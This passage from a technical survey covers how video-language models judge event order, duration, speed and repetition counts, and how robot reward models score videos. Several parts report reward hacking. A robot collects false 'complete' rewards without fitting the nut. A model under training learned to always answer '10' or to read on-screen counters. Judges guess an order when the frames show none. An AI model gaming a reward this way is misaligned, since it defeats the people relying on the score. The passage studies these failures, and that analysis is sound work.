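| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 96.8% | 91.3% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (closed) | 92.0% | 96.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | 95.0% | 83.3% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.0% | 69.5% | 33.0% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning | 86.6% | 81.7% | 51.5% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 67.3% | 40.9% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 93.3% | 68.4% | 48.4% |
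| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6% | 32.9% | 23.1% |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9% | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 56.6% | 68.3% | 20.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 81.3% | 0.9% | 3.1% |

The strongest closed models can now order two events in a few frames almost without error, and they usually recognise when the frames don't show the order. The best open models are nearly as good at ordering, but many open models pick an order even when the frames don't show one. Of the twelve open models that ran without a reasoning step, ten answered "unclear" in fewer than half of the cases where it was correct. Six of the sixteen open configurations scored below 48.7% on the whole benchmark, which is the score a model would get by always answering "unclear".

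### A glimpse of one action

The open models were most likely to decline to choose an order when the frames showed neither action. When one action was visible, many chose an order. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered "unclear" in 74.4% of cases with neither action visible, but in only 6.5% of cases with one. In one example, its reasoning version wrote that no frame showed the second action, then answered that the first action came first.

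When only one action was visible, it had come first 52.6% of the time. The models that committed to an answer put it first in 52% to 88% of cases. This bias would favour a robot that is told to "wash the plate, then dry it" but only washes it, in full view. A judge that has to say which action came first may answer "washing", even though the robot never dried the plate.

These unsupported answers were still better than chance. Among answers that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the options, between 58% and 84% matched the true order, depending on the model. The frames evidently contain hints that favour one order without proving it. A test that forces a choice would count such guesses as understanding, and a reward function that must always return a number would give them credit.

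Reasoning before answering helped a great deal. Feng and colleagues could switch reasoning on and off in two of the models, and with it on, both got better at ordering events and at declining to answer. But reasoning also introduced a mistake. In one selection of frames, a green object was already in place in the first frame and a red one appeared later, and Qwen3.8-27B reasoned that the green one must have come first. This is probably true of the world, but the question was about what happened during the recording, and nothing showed that anyone placed the green object then. When the frames started after the first action, the open models with reasoning answered "unclear" in only 11% to 57% of cases, compared with 80% to 94% for the closed models. If such answers were used as a reward, the mistake would give a robot credit for a step that somebody else had completed before it started.

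Adding the two decisive frames helped the models, but the two extra frames in P made little difference. With the decisive frames, nearly all the models that had correctly declined on L could order the events in K about as well as in K selections generally. A judge that can report that the order is unclear could therefore request frames from the gap, if the robot has stored them.

### More than two events

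Feng and colleagues' recordings show ordinary actions in pairs, played forwards. An instruction with eight steps has seven pairs of neighbouring steps. If a judge orders each pair correctly 97.7% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all seven right only 85% of the time. That estimate may be too low, because real mistakes cluster in difficult families. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 97.3% of all questions correctly. If its errors were spread at random, about 80% of families would have had no mistakes, but 90.5% had none. The estimate also ignores the difficulties that length adds, however, such as repeated actions and more frames to search.

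Noticing that a sequence is out of order is a separate problem. In *What's the Catch?*, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) swapped two neighbouring frames in short sequences of colliding objects, traffic and competitive diving, and asked whether anything was out of order. Guessing would be right half the time. The best result among five small open models was 57.4%, while people scored between 75.0% and 91.7% on samples from the same material. The models could spot a frame of pure noise, a much more obvious fault, up to 99.6% of the time. A 32-billion-parameter model did better than the smaller ones, but using sequences of up to 16 frames did not help. When asked to locate the swap, Qwen3-VL-8B tended to name the second position wherever the swap was. The study included no closed models.

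A good score on other benchmarks doesn't guarantee that a model is sensitive to order. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested nine reward models for generated video on pairs of clips, one of which had been altered. The models did worst when the altered clip had shuffled frames or held one frame still. The models that ranked second and third on the shuffled clips were right on only 57.9% and 55.6% of the pairs they decided. None of five published benchmarks reliably predicted how the models would rank on this test.

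Anyone who plans to use a model as a judge can run a similar check on their own task by rearranging the steps in a successful recording and seeing whether the score drops. Shuffling single frames is a poor test because the video looks broken, and the model may score it lower for that alone. Recording the robot doing the same steps smoothly in the wrong order is better, since a robot in training can produce that kind of video.

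## Do video-language models perceive duration, speed and number?

The order of events isn't enough to judge "stir the soup for three minutes", "stir slowly" or "knock five times". Duration and speed require timestamps or a known frame rate, because recordings of slow and fast stirring can contain the same pictures in the same order and differ only in the time between them. Number requires a running count, because the fifth knock looks just like the fourth. All three also require frames close enough together to show what happened.

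### What the time between frames adds

Suppose a camera takes a picture every $\Delta$ seconds. The drawer is open in $n$ consecutive pictures and shut in the ones just before and after. If nobody shut and reopened it between pictures, the time $D$ that it stayed open satisfies

$$(n-1)\,\Delta < D < (n+1)\,\Delta .$$

With eight frames spread over the kitchen robot's half-minute video, $\Delta$ is about 4.3 seconds. If four of them show the drawer open, it was open for somewhere between 13 and 21 seconds. At ten frames a second, the same formula gives the duration to within a tenth of a second either way. Without $\Delta$, the duration can't be calculated from the frames.

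Speed depends on $\Delta$ too. If the spoon moves ten centimetres between two frames, its average speed is at least one metre per second if the frames are 0.1 seconds apart, but could be as low as ten centimetres per second if they are one second apart.

Rahman found that models' accuracy on questions about speed depends much less on frame order than on having several frames. In two families of open models, providing the full clip instead of one frame raised accuracy on these questions by 11 points, while shuffling the frames lowered it by only one to five points. This may be because a shuffled clip still shows how far things moved overall. Rahman also changed the spacing of the position labels that Qwen3-VL receives with its frames, and found that the model does not use this spacing to work out the playback rate.

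### Tests of duration and speed

*TimeBlind* includes separate sets of paired videos for duration, speed and repetition. In one pair, a person picks up a cup twice in one video and three times in the other. The table shows how often four models got all four answers about a pair right. People did so for 98.2% of pairs across the whole test.

| What differs | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
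|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long an event lasts | 46.4% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| How two events compare, such as which lasted longer | 50.0% | 45.5% | 18.2% | 25.0% |
| How fast an event happens | 57.1% | 21.4% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| How often an event happens | 27.8% | 30.6% | 19.4% | 13.9% |

Each row covers only about 28 to 44 pairs, so small differences mean little. The models received one frame per second, which is enough to tell a long hold from a brief one but could miss a quick pick-up. Gemini 3 Pro's score on the whole test rose from 48.2% to 56.2% at five frames per second, but fell back to 49.7% at ten.

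A model can also estimate duration by marking when an action starts and ends. *EgoActionBench* (2026) tests this on first-person videos and scores the overlap between the marked interval and the true one. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 39.1 out of 100 for actions of at least five seconds, but 3.6 for actions under half a second. Part of this drop occurs because the same timing error lowers the score more for a shorter action. If the model marks an interval of the right length but half a second late, the overlap is 82% for a five-second action and zero for a 0.4-second action.

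*Seeing Fast and Slow* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested estimates of playback speed on 111 videos whose speed was known. A human expert, who could adjust the playback until the motion looked natural, was typically off by a factor of 1.6. Gemini 2.5, which received eight frames per second, was typically off by a factor of 4.8. With an error that large, it could judge a clip slowed to a tenth of normal speed to be playing at about half speed. Gemini also had to decide whether the speed changed in the middle of a two-second clip. It was right 59.5% of the time, while a simple measure of movement between frames was right 80.4%.

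Wu and colleagues' own model was off by a factor of 1.9, close to the human expert. Part of its training needed no labels, because playing a clip $k$ times faster should make the estimated speed $k$ times higher. If $f(V)$ is the estimate for clip $V$, and $V^k$ is the faster version, the training penalty is

$$\left[\log f(V^k) - \log\big(k\, f(V)\big)\right]^2 .$$

Suppose the model estimates 0.5 for a clip and 0.6 for the same clip at double speed. The second estimate should have been twice the first, or 1, so the penalty is $(\log 0.6 - \log 1)^2 \approx 0.26$. A model that doubled all its estimates would get the same penalties, so the researchers added some clips of known speed to fix the scale. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) also trained a model on clips at altered playback rates, which raised its scores on speed questions from outside benchmarks by 33 to 38 points.

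Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people who deliberately move slowly can mislead their model. This is a problem for "stir slowly", because a robot that obeys may look like one in a slowed-down video. But the robot's designer knows the frame rate and can calculate the speed from the spoon's positions. The designer still has to decide what counts as slow, for example one circle every four seconds.

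Similarly, a model can judge "stir for three minutes" without a sense of duration if it decides whether the robot is stirring in each one-second window and a program adds up the seconds. As with spills, the rule for passing has to allow for the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly rejects 5% of the 180 windows at random, allowing 18 rejections would let a robot that stirs throughout pass nearly every time, but a robot that rests for several seconds would usually pass too.

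### Counting bounces, blinks and lasting changes

Ordinary videos with more events also tend to be longer or busier, which makes it hard to tell why a model miscounts. Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Low-Frequency Trap* by generating 2,190 animations, each 24 seconds long, in which a program set the time of every event. A third showed a ball bouncing off walls, a third showed an object blinking, and the rest showed a display that switched from one state to another and stayed there until the next change. The animations had 0 to 12 events, at frequencies from one every two seconds to four per second. Each combination had ten versions with different colours, shapes and starting times.

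The main model was Gemini 3.6 Flash, which received about one frame per second. Baskar and colleagues called a count reliable at a given frequency if the model got at least eight of the ten versions right for that count and for every smaller count above zero.

| Event | Correct totals overall | Highest reliable count, one event every 2 seconds | Highest reliable count, one per second | Highest reliable count, three every 2 seconds |
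|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | 37.1% | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Bounce | 19.6% | 10 | none | none |
| Blink | 6.4% | none | none | none |

A lasting change resembles an achievement, such as a drawer coming open, because its result stays visible. A blink is momentary and leaves nothing behind. A bounce is also momentary, but the ball travels in a new direction until it hits the next wall, so later frames contain some evidence of it. The scores follow the same order as the amount of evidence each event leaves. This doesn't prove that the evidence caused the difference, because the three kinds of animation also look different.

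OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar gap between lasting changes and blinks. Given two frames per second, it counted the lasting changes correctly in 55.5% of animations and the blinks in 14.4%.

The low frame rate, one frame per second, probably explains much of Gemini's result. When the display changes once per second, each state lasts long enough to appear in a frame. At 1.5 changes per second, twelve changes take just over seven seconds, and no more than ten of the thirteen states can appear in the frames. Gemini's reliable range for lasting changes therefore shrank at the speed where the frames stopped showing every state. With five or more events at 2.5 per second or faster, Gemini got only 0.2% of totals right, but in most of those animations even a perfect observer could not have counted the events from the frames.

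More frames helped less than this explanation implies. At four frames per second, every state of the display lasts long enough to appear in the sampled frames, yet the share of correct totals for lasting changes rose only from about 37% to 41%. Qwen3-VL-235B, which received two frames per second, could not reliably count even a single lasting change at the lowest frequency.

For bounces, going from one to four frames per second raised the share of correct totals from 19.6% to 29.3%. Baskar and colleagues also asked Gemini to list the time of each event, and scored its list against the program's record using F1, which is high only if most of the listed events are real and most of the real events are listed. With the extra frames, F1 fell from 36.6% to 3.7%. In 28.3% of trials, the total was right although the list was poor.

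The change of format may have contributed to this, because Gemini received a video file in the original test and still images in the denser one. It may have detected some bounces but given them the wrong times. Even so, a correct total was weak evidence that Gemini had found the bounces. If a robot's reward depended only on the total, these answers would look like accurate observation.

### Brief events in varied videos

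Events in a kitchen are less regular than those in simple animations, and the background is busier. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 questions about brief events in videos of sports, animals, machinery, computer screens and other subjects. A question might depend on the instant when a ball changes direction, for example. In a sample of 300 questions, 87.7% of the decisive events lasted a second or less.

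People answered 84.3% of a sample of the questions correctly. The best of 34 models, the closed model Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6%, and most open models scored below 25%. A model got credit for a multiple-choice question only if it chose the right answer in every arrangement of the options.

Counting was the hardest task for most of the models, but not for people. Seed-2.0-Pro was right on 50.4% of questions about whether something happened and 31.1% of questions about how many times it happened. People were right on 81.1% and 82.4%, respectively.

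Counting also depends on frame order. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the frames, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on counting questions fell from 21.4% to 11.0%, while its accuracy on questions about whether something happened hardly changed. For example, two frames of a raised hand and two of a lowered hand show the hand moving down twice in the order up, down, up, down, but only once in the order up, up, down, down.

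Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five, then fell to 36.6% at 16. Qwen3.5-27B gained less than two points over the same range. To find out whether missing frames explained the remaining errors, two people examined the frames that open models had received at eight frames per second for 300 questions. The frames contained enough evidence to answer 278 to 291 of the questions, depending on the model, but the models answered only 21.2% to 31.6% of those correctly.

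Neither Liu and colleagues nor Baskar and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon, the models that could order two events almost without error. These newer models may therefore count better than the ones they tested.

### Missing frames, missed events and lost counts

Suppose the kitchen robot knocks five times and the judge reports three knocks. The frames may not have shown all five, the judge may have failed to register some that they did show, or it may have registered all five but miscounted them. Each cause needs a different remedy, and two checks can help tell them apart.

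A designer can first show a person exactly the frames that the model received. If the person can't find five knocks either, the problem is the camera or the choice of frames, and a better model won't help. The designer can take more frames per second, or divide the recording into shorter windows if the model accepts only a fixed number of frames. In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) tested models on clips of up to 20 repeated movements, mostly exercises. For clips with 20 repetitions, going from one frame per repetition to eight reduced the average error of the open model Cosmos-Reason2-8B from 14.0 repetitions to 4.6.

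Letting software select frames that seem relevant to the question is less promising. One such method in Liu and colleagues' study captured 567 of 609 brief events, while evenly spaced frames captured 582. For knocks, a microphone may work better than any choice of frames.

If the person can find all five knocks, the designer can ask the model to list them with their times. If some are missing from the list, the model probably failed to detect them. More frames may then add little, and the designer needs a model better at recognising the event. Programs built to count repetitions are one option. In Khoshnoodi and Bargal's tests on clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, the specialist program ESCounts came within one of the true number 65.6% of the time. None of seven general video-language models did so more than 22.2% of the time.

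Baskar and colleagues found cases in which Gemini listed all five or six events correctly but gave a total that was too low. The error in such cases is in the counting, and having an ordinary program count the entries in the list fixes it. A reward machine can also count the events during the task.

It is harder to measure how often models lose count. Baskar and colleagues put a trial in this category if the model's total was wrong but its list of events had an F1 score of at least 80%. This was true of 29.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's trials at one frame per second, compared with 2.3% of Gemini's. But a model that lists eight of ten events, with no false ones, has an F1 score of 89%. If it answers "eight", its total is wrong because it missed two events, even though it counted its own list correctly. The 29.7% therefore probably includes some trials in which the model missed events but did not lose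 count.

Another of their experiments made the bounces easy to find by giving Gemini three frames for each one, taken at the contact and a tenth of a second before and after it. The correct answer was the number of frames divided by three. Accuracy was nearly perfect up to five bounces but fell to 66% for six, 57% for eight, and almost zero for ten or more. Gemini no longer had to search the frames for bounces, so the remaining errors probably came mostly from counting them.

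The same treatment had mixed effects on models' accuracy on lasting changes. Gemini's accuracy fell to 6.3%, which Baskar and colleagues attribute to losing the frames that showed each state persisting. But Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 26.6% to 69.4%, so this explanation can't apply to every model.

Khoshnoodi and Bargal trained a linear probe to read the number of repetitions from the models' last layer, just before the models produce their answers. The probe was substantially more accurate than the answers, which clustered around a few numbers. This suggests that some models contain better information about number than their answers reflect. However, the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on this task and the models were not.

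They also argue that missing frames can't explain why high counts are harder. Even with eight frames per repetition, Qwen3-VL-8B's average error rose from 2.9 for clips with five repetitions to 7.9 for clips with 20. The model would therefore do worse at checking whether a robot knocked exactly 20 times than exactly five. As a share of the true number, though, the error fell from 59% to 39%.

Training a general model to count can help if the training videos show every repetition. *PushupBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 446 exercise clips. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave the exact number for 42.1% of them. GPT-5 was right on 10.9%, barely better than always answering "10", which would be right on 9.9% because people often exercise in sets of ten.

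Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-4B with a reward based on how close its answer was to the true number. In many of their first 968 clips, the repetitions were too fast for the frame rate, and accuracy fell from 8.2% to 5.9%. During early training, some versions of the model learned to answer "10" regardless of the video, and others read on-screen counters and timers. The researchers removed the source with the fast clips, all clips whose answer was ten, and those with on-screen clues. Training on the remaining 391 clips raised accuracy to 14.5%.

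## Robot reward models that read the whole video

A robot in training needs a reward after every attempt, and often after every frame. Several research groups have built reward models that compute this reward from a video and an instruction. Earlier models compared single images with text. For example, LIV, a CLIP-style model further trained on videos of people, estimates progress from the distance between the current frame's vector and the goal's.

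### Why shuffle a video?

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the frames of an entire recording and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each. They called the method Generative Value Learning. It needs no training on robots, but it does need a definition of the right answer. In an expert's recording of $T$ frames, the progress at frame $t$ is

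$$v_t = \frac{t}{T},$$

so halfway through the recording counts as halfway through the task.

When the frames arrived in order, the model tended to answer with steadily rising percentages, whatever the robot was doing. For a smooth expert recording these answers would be nearly perfect, and the model could produce them without looking at the pictures. Ma and colleagues therefore removed the cue:

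1. The model receives the instruction and the first frame, marked as the start.
2. It receives the frames in random order.
3. It gives a percentage for each frame, with its previous answers still in view, which helps to keep the answers consistent.

The first frame stays in place because many robot videos look just as plausible played backwards. If the first frame shows the drawer closed, the model can place frames where the drawer is open wider later in the sequence.

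To test the method, Ma and colleagues ranked each video's frames by predicted progress and compared the ranking with the true order. The *order correlation* between the two is 1 if they agree, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. On 1,000 videos from 50 collections of robot recordings, the correlations were mostly high. LIV's estimates for written goals were no better than random.

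If a video's frames are shuffled, a model can't determine which of two identical-looking moments came later. This is probably why Parac and colleagues got better progress estimates from shuffled frames when objects turned yellow after being visited.

### A score from 1 to 5 for the ending

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to give each attempt a single score from 1 to 5. A 1 means that the final state shows no relevant change, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement missing, and a 5 means that the final state meets every requirement. They chose five levels after finding that simulated robots learned almost as well from a model's progress scores as from the simulator's own reward, but much less well from a model's verdicts of success or failure.

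Most public robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures from them in two ways. *Relabelling* pairs a video with new instructions. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans instructions that the video fulfils to different degrees. A smaller model then writes one instruction for each score from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini checks them. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress on putting the pepper on a shelf, and as no success at cleaning the pot. *Clipping* ends the video early but keeps the original instruction. The full training set has 45,072 examples, including the original successes and a set of real attempts that people had scored.

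The test set has 2,831 attempts by 14 kinds of robot, and a person checked the score of each one. A model's error is the average distance between its scores and the correct ones. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026), which describes a set of open Nvidia models for labelling robot recordings, reports results for newer models on the same test.

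| Model | Average error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.400 | Leng and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 | Leng and colleagues |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | Lee and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 | Leng and colleagues |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | Lee and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 | Leng and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | Lee and colleagues |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.845 | Lee and colleagues |
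| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | Lee and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 | Leng and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.892 | Lee and colleagues |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | Lee and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.485 | Lee and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.607 | Lee and colleagues |

GPT-5 mini's good result needs some discounting because the model helped create and check the labels, and the people who verified them could read its reasons. On the 1,000 attempts that people had scored from scratch, its error was 0.862, slightly worse than the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B's 0.847. RoboReward-8B, which is Qwen3-VL-8B after the extra training, had an error of 0.768 on the same attempts. Its improvement over Qwen3-VL-8B was about a third as large as on the full test, where most of the failures were manufactured.

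Some errors were unrelated to time. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robots, misjudged two attempts to pull out a drawer, though a clear picture of the final scene would have been enough to judge either one. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the drawer stayed closed. When Lee and colleagues prompted it for a description of the video, the description had the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. It gave a 2 to an attempt in which the drawer opened, and its description ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. It also gave a 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was supposed to put the toy.

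The researchers then trained a real robot arm with different rewards and tested each result 20 times.

| Reward | Put the monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person's verdict | 75% | 90% |

False successes can disrupt training even more when the model judges the attempt at every step. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to judge after each new frame whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg. The model often classified the task as complete while the robot was still picking up the nut. During training, the robot collected more and more of this reward but never completed the task.

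To fix this, Gumbsch and colleagues automatically rewrote the instruction and tested each version on clips from 3 to 10 demonstrations, with each clip ending at a different moment. Each version's score was the share of unfinished clips that the model correctly rejected, plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips that it accepted. A perfect instruction scores 1.01, but one that makes the model reject everything still scores 1. The search could get stuck on such instructions, so they ran it several times and kept the best result.

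### Comparing two attempts

It is hard to say what percentage of a task a failed attempt completed, but often easy to say which of two attempts was better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, used both kinds of information. Their collection has more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failures without any progress labels. The model takes one or two videos, each reduced to eight frames during training, and learns three things:

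1. For each frame of the first video, it estimates progress. In expert recordings the target is again $t/T$.
2. For each of those frames, it estimates whether the task is complete. In an expert recording, only the last frame counts as complete.
3. Given two videos, it predicts which one carries out the instruction better.

The pairs come from three sources. Some show a better and a worse attempt at the same task. Some show two different tasks, and the video that doesn't match the instruction gets a progress target of zero throughout. In the rest, one video runs forward and the other includes a stretch that runs backwards, where the progress targets fall. Both videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

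The comparisons barely affect the order correlation. Liang and colleagues also measured whether the final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts correctly. Their ranking measure is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table shows results on recordings from unfamiliar scenes.

| Training | Order correlation | Ranking of attempts | Average gap between success and failure |
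|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first model orders the frames of a successful video almost perfectly, yet gives successes and failures nearly the same final score. The contrast was sharper in a second experiment, on recordings of failures and corrections. After training on them, an ordinary Qwen3-VL-4B had an order correlation of 0.727 but a ranking score of only 0.102. Robometer, which was not trained on those recordings, had a lower order correlation (0.652) and a much better ranking score (0.436).

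The order correlation no longer separates the best models. Leng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.997 for both GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 on successful recordings from unfamiliar scenes, but ranking scores of 0.823 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.635 for Kimi K3. Flora-Rewarder scores 0.720 on ranking, and Robometer about 0.655.

Better ranking also seems to help robots learn. On a real one-stage task, training with Robometer's reward raised a robot's success rate from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward-4B's reward raised it to 55%, as measured over 20 trials. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

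### When a later frame is not a better one

Generative Value Learning and Robometer's progress labels both equate progress with elapsed time. This works reasonably well for an accomplishment that the robot carries out steadily and without mistakes. When the kitchen robot peels six potatoes this way, later frames show more peeled potatoes. Elapsed time differs from Krifka's measure, which is how much of the object is finished, but the two rise together.

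Stirring has no endpoint to approach, so where a recording ends depends only on when somebody stopped the camera. Suppose a recording shows ten identical circles of the spoon. When the spoon is halfway round, the label is 0.05 in the first circle, 0.15 in the second and 0.95 in the last, though the frames look the same. A model that takes single frames can do no better than predict the average, 0.5. A model that also sees earlier frames could learn to track elapsed time, but then it might give rising scores to a robot that just stands beside the pot.

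A similar problem affects "keep the door open". If the door is open from the first frame, the robot meets the goal throughout, but the labels start near zero and climb. Elapsed time is a sensible measure only if the instruction sets a duration, as in "stir for two minutes", and the robot stirs or holds the door open for that whole time.

Reward models with such labels may still notice some failures at activities. In a test of failure detection on 100 attempts at seven tasks, Robometer scored 0.90 out of 1 for stirring a pot, and RoboReward-4B scored 0.95. But the test had only about 14 attempts per task, and half of all the failures were irreversible ones, such as drops and spills, which tend to leave visible evidence.

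The assumption fails most clearly when a robot loses progress it has already made. Suppose five evenly spaced frames show a robot that has completed 0%, 40%, 20%, 60% and 100% of its task, because it dropped something after the second frame. A model that reports these percentages exactly has an order correlation of 0.9, while one that counts upward without using the pictures scores 1. Ma and colleagues treat a low order correlation as a sign of a poor recording. This is reasonable if the model is good, but a low score alone can't show whether the model or the robot made the mistake.

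Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event2Reward* how errors in estimated progress can mislead a robot in training. Many systems reward the change in estimated progress from one step to the next. If a cup slips back onto the table but the model's estimate still rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the robot receives a reward of 0.05 for dropping it (ignoring discounting).

Running videos backwards, as Robometer's training does, supplies examples of falling progress, but they are a poor substitute for real mistakes. A reversed film of a robot lifting a cup shows the robot lowering it carefully. Nie and colleagues instead used real executions in which annotators had marked where progress stalled, fell or recovered. Nobody has to say how much progress a drop destroys, only that the moments after it should score lower than the moment before it and the moment of recovery. If those two moments have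 estimates $\bar p_a$ and $\bar p_r$, the training penalty for a frame $t$ in between is

$$\big[\max\big(0,\; p_t - \min(\bar p_a, \bar p_r) + m\big)\big]^2,$$

where $m$ is the required gap. With estimates of 0.60 before the drop and 0.65 after recovery, and a gap of 0.10, a frame with the cup on the table incurs no penalty at 0.50 or below. At 0.55 it incurs $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. Successful recordings without such events still get time labels, which fix the scale.

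On three precise part-insertion tasks, real robots trained for 30 minutes with this reward succeeded 60.0% of the time on average, compared with 37.8% for Robometer. On three easier tasks, the figures were 90.0% and 81.7%.

### Drops, recoveries and memory

In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) released ReSTEP, a set of recordings for testing whether models follow setbacks during a task. It has 3,156 episodes, almost 16 hours, of a two-armed robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong, such as a grasp that closed on nothing. Mistakes occur in 263 episodes, but every episode ends in success, so a perfect judge of final results would give them all the same score.

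The progress labels rise evenly within each stage, fall during a marked error, and then rise faster to reach the planned value at the end of the stage. Suppose a stage lasts 100 frames and takes progress from 0.25 to 0.50, or 0.0025 per frame. If an error begins after 40 frames, progress has reached 0.35. It falls at the same rate during the 20 frames of the error, to 0.30, and then rises by 0.005 per frame to reach 0.50 in the remaining 40 frames. The size of the fall depends on how long the error lasts, not on how much work it destroys. A bottle that drops in half a second lowers progress only slightly, even if the robot has to start the stage again.

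Some stages of a task look so similar that a model can't tell them apart from one frame. For example, a kitchen robot holding a plate above the sink may be about to wash it or may have just finished. If progress is 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, a model that averages them outputs 0.5, which is wrong in both cases.

Wang and colleagues built a model, REMORA, to estimate a robot's progress when two stages of a task look similar. It keeps a small memory for each camera and updates it with every new frame, so information from long ago can affect the current estimate. It then assigns a probability to each of 201 levels of progress, so it can represent two separate possibilities. Finally, it picks the probability peak closest to its previous estimate. The estimate can still fall after a mistake, but it is less likely to jump back and forth between similar stages.

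On the parcels, the researchers compared the memory with versions that received only four recent moments.

| What the model could draw on | Average error, in percentage points of progress |
|---|---|
| Four moments from the last 0.1 seconds | 1.49 |
| Four moments from the last second | 1.20 |
| Four moments from the last 3 seconds | 1.14 |
| Memory of the whole episode so far | 1.10 |

A longer history helped, but most of the gain came from extending it to about a second. Memory reduced the error by only about 3% compared with the 3-second version. The comparison included no single-frame model, and it gives almost no evidence about mistakes because only one of the 196 test episodes contained one.

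In the bottle task, 25 of the 120 test episodes contained mistakes, but the researchers did not test a version without memory there. They did test using the median of the predicted distribution instead of its peak, which raised the error from 3.3 to 6.0 points. REMORA had a slightly smaller error than SARM, an earlier model built around task stages (3.3 against 3.5 points), although SARM put the frames in better order, with a correlation of 0.978 against 0.959.

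### Reading everything and scoring the result

A reward model can receive the whole video and still score only the final state. Flora-Rewarder receives up to 64 frames spread over the complete attempt, always including the first and last. But the prompt for its outcome score describes the model as a judge of "terminal success" and asks for a number from 1 to 5. RoboReward's labels also follow a rubric based only on the final state. A model trained this way may use the middle of the video to infer what happened to a hidden object, but still give a 5 whether the robot shut the cupboard gently or slammed it.

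The model might consider earlier frames when given an instruction such as "carry the soup to the table without spilling", since the prompt doesn't rule that out. But a low error on RoboReward's test would be little evidence that it does, because the test's labels describe how the videos end.

With a different prompt, the same Flora model labels every half second of video as normal, suboptimal or a failure. It is given a few seconds of later video for each label, because a loose grip may become obvious only when the object falls. A later recovery doesn't improve the label of the earlier mistake. These labels could suit stirring better than a percentage, since good stirring can be normal without bringing anything closer to completion.

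Leng and colleagues tested failure detection on 40 episodes with 300 failure moments. Flora-Rewarder found 53.3% of them and GPT-6 Astra found none, partly because Astra labelled dropped parts and missed grasps as suboptimal. But Flora also labelled about 11% of the 3,942 normal moments as failures, giving roughly 430 false alarms and 160 correct ones. A person searching a large archive for mistakes could tolerate this ratio, but if a robot lost reward at every alarm, most of the penalties would be for normal behavior.

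Even Flora's moment-by-moment labels lose information when they become a progress score. For the order correlation, the researchers gave each moment a value $q$ of 0 for a failure, 0.5 for suboptimal and 1 for normal, and calculated progress as

$$\text{progress at } t = \hat y \; \frac{q_1 + \dots + q_t}{q_1 + \dots + q_T},$$

where $\hat y$ is the outcome score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. (The model's probabilities give values in between.) Since $q$ is never negative, this number can't fall. If the robot drops the cup back onto the table, progress pauses at most. If every moment is normal, it rises in a straight line with time, which the order correlation rewards with a perfect score.

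In Flora's third prompt, the user sets the criteria by listing the steps of a task and the points available for each. People had graded 40 attempts at 10 tasks with such lists. On a scale where a perfect attempt earns 1, GPT-6 Astra's grades differed from theirs by an average of 0.036 and Flora-Rewarder's by 0.065. A user could assign points to "stirs for two minutes" or "unplugs the toaster before opening it".

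## Rewarding the process or the outcome

A *process-based* reward depends on how an agent behaves, and an *outcome-based* reward depends only on the result. A user who assigns points to "unplugs the toaster before opening it" rewards the robot's process. RoboReward receives the whole video but scores only how the attempt ends, so its reward is outcome-based. The distinction between process and outcome is therefore separate from the one between snapshots and trajectories.

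### What the judge sees and what it rewards

Let $l$ be the instruction, $s_T$ the situation at the end, and $\tau_{\le t}$ everything that has happened up to step $t$. The simplest outcome-based reward is

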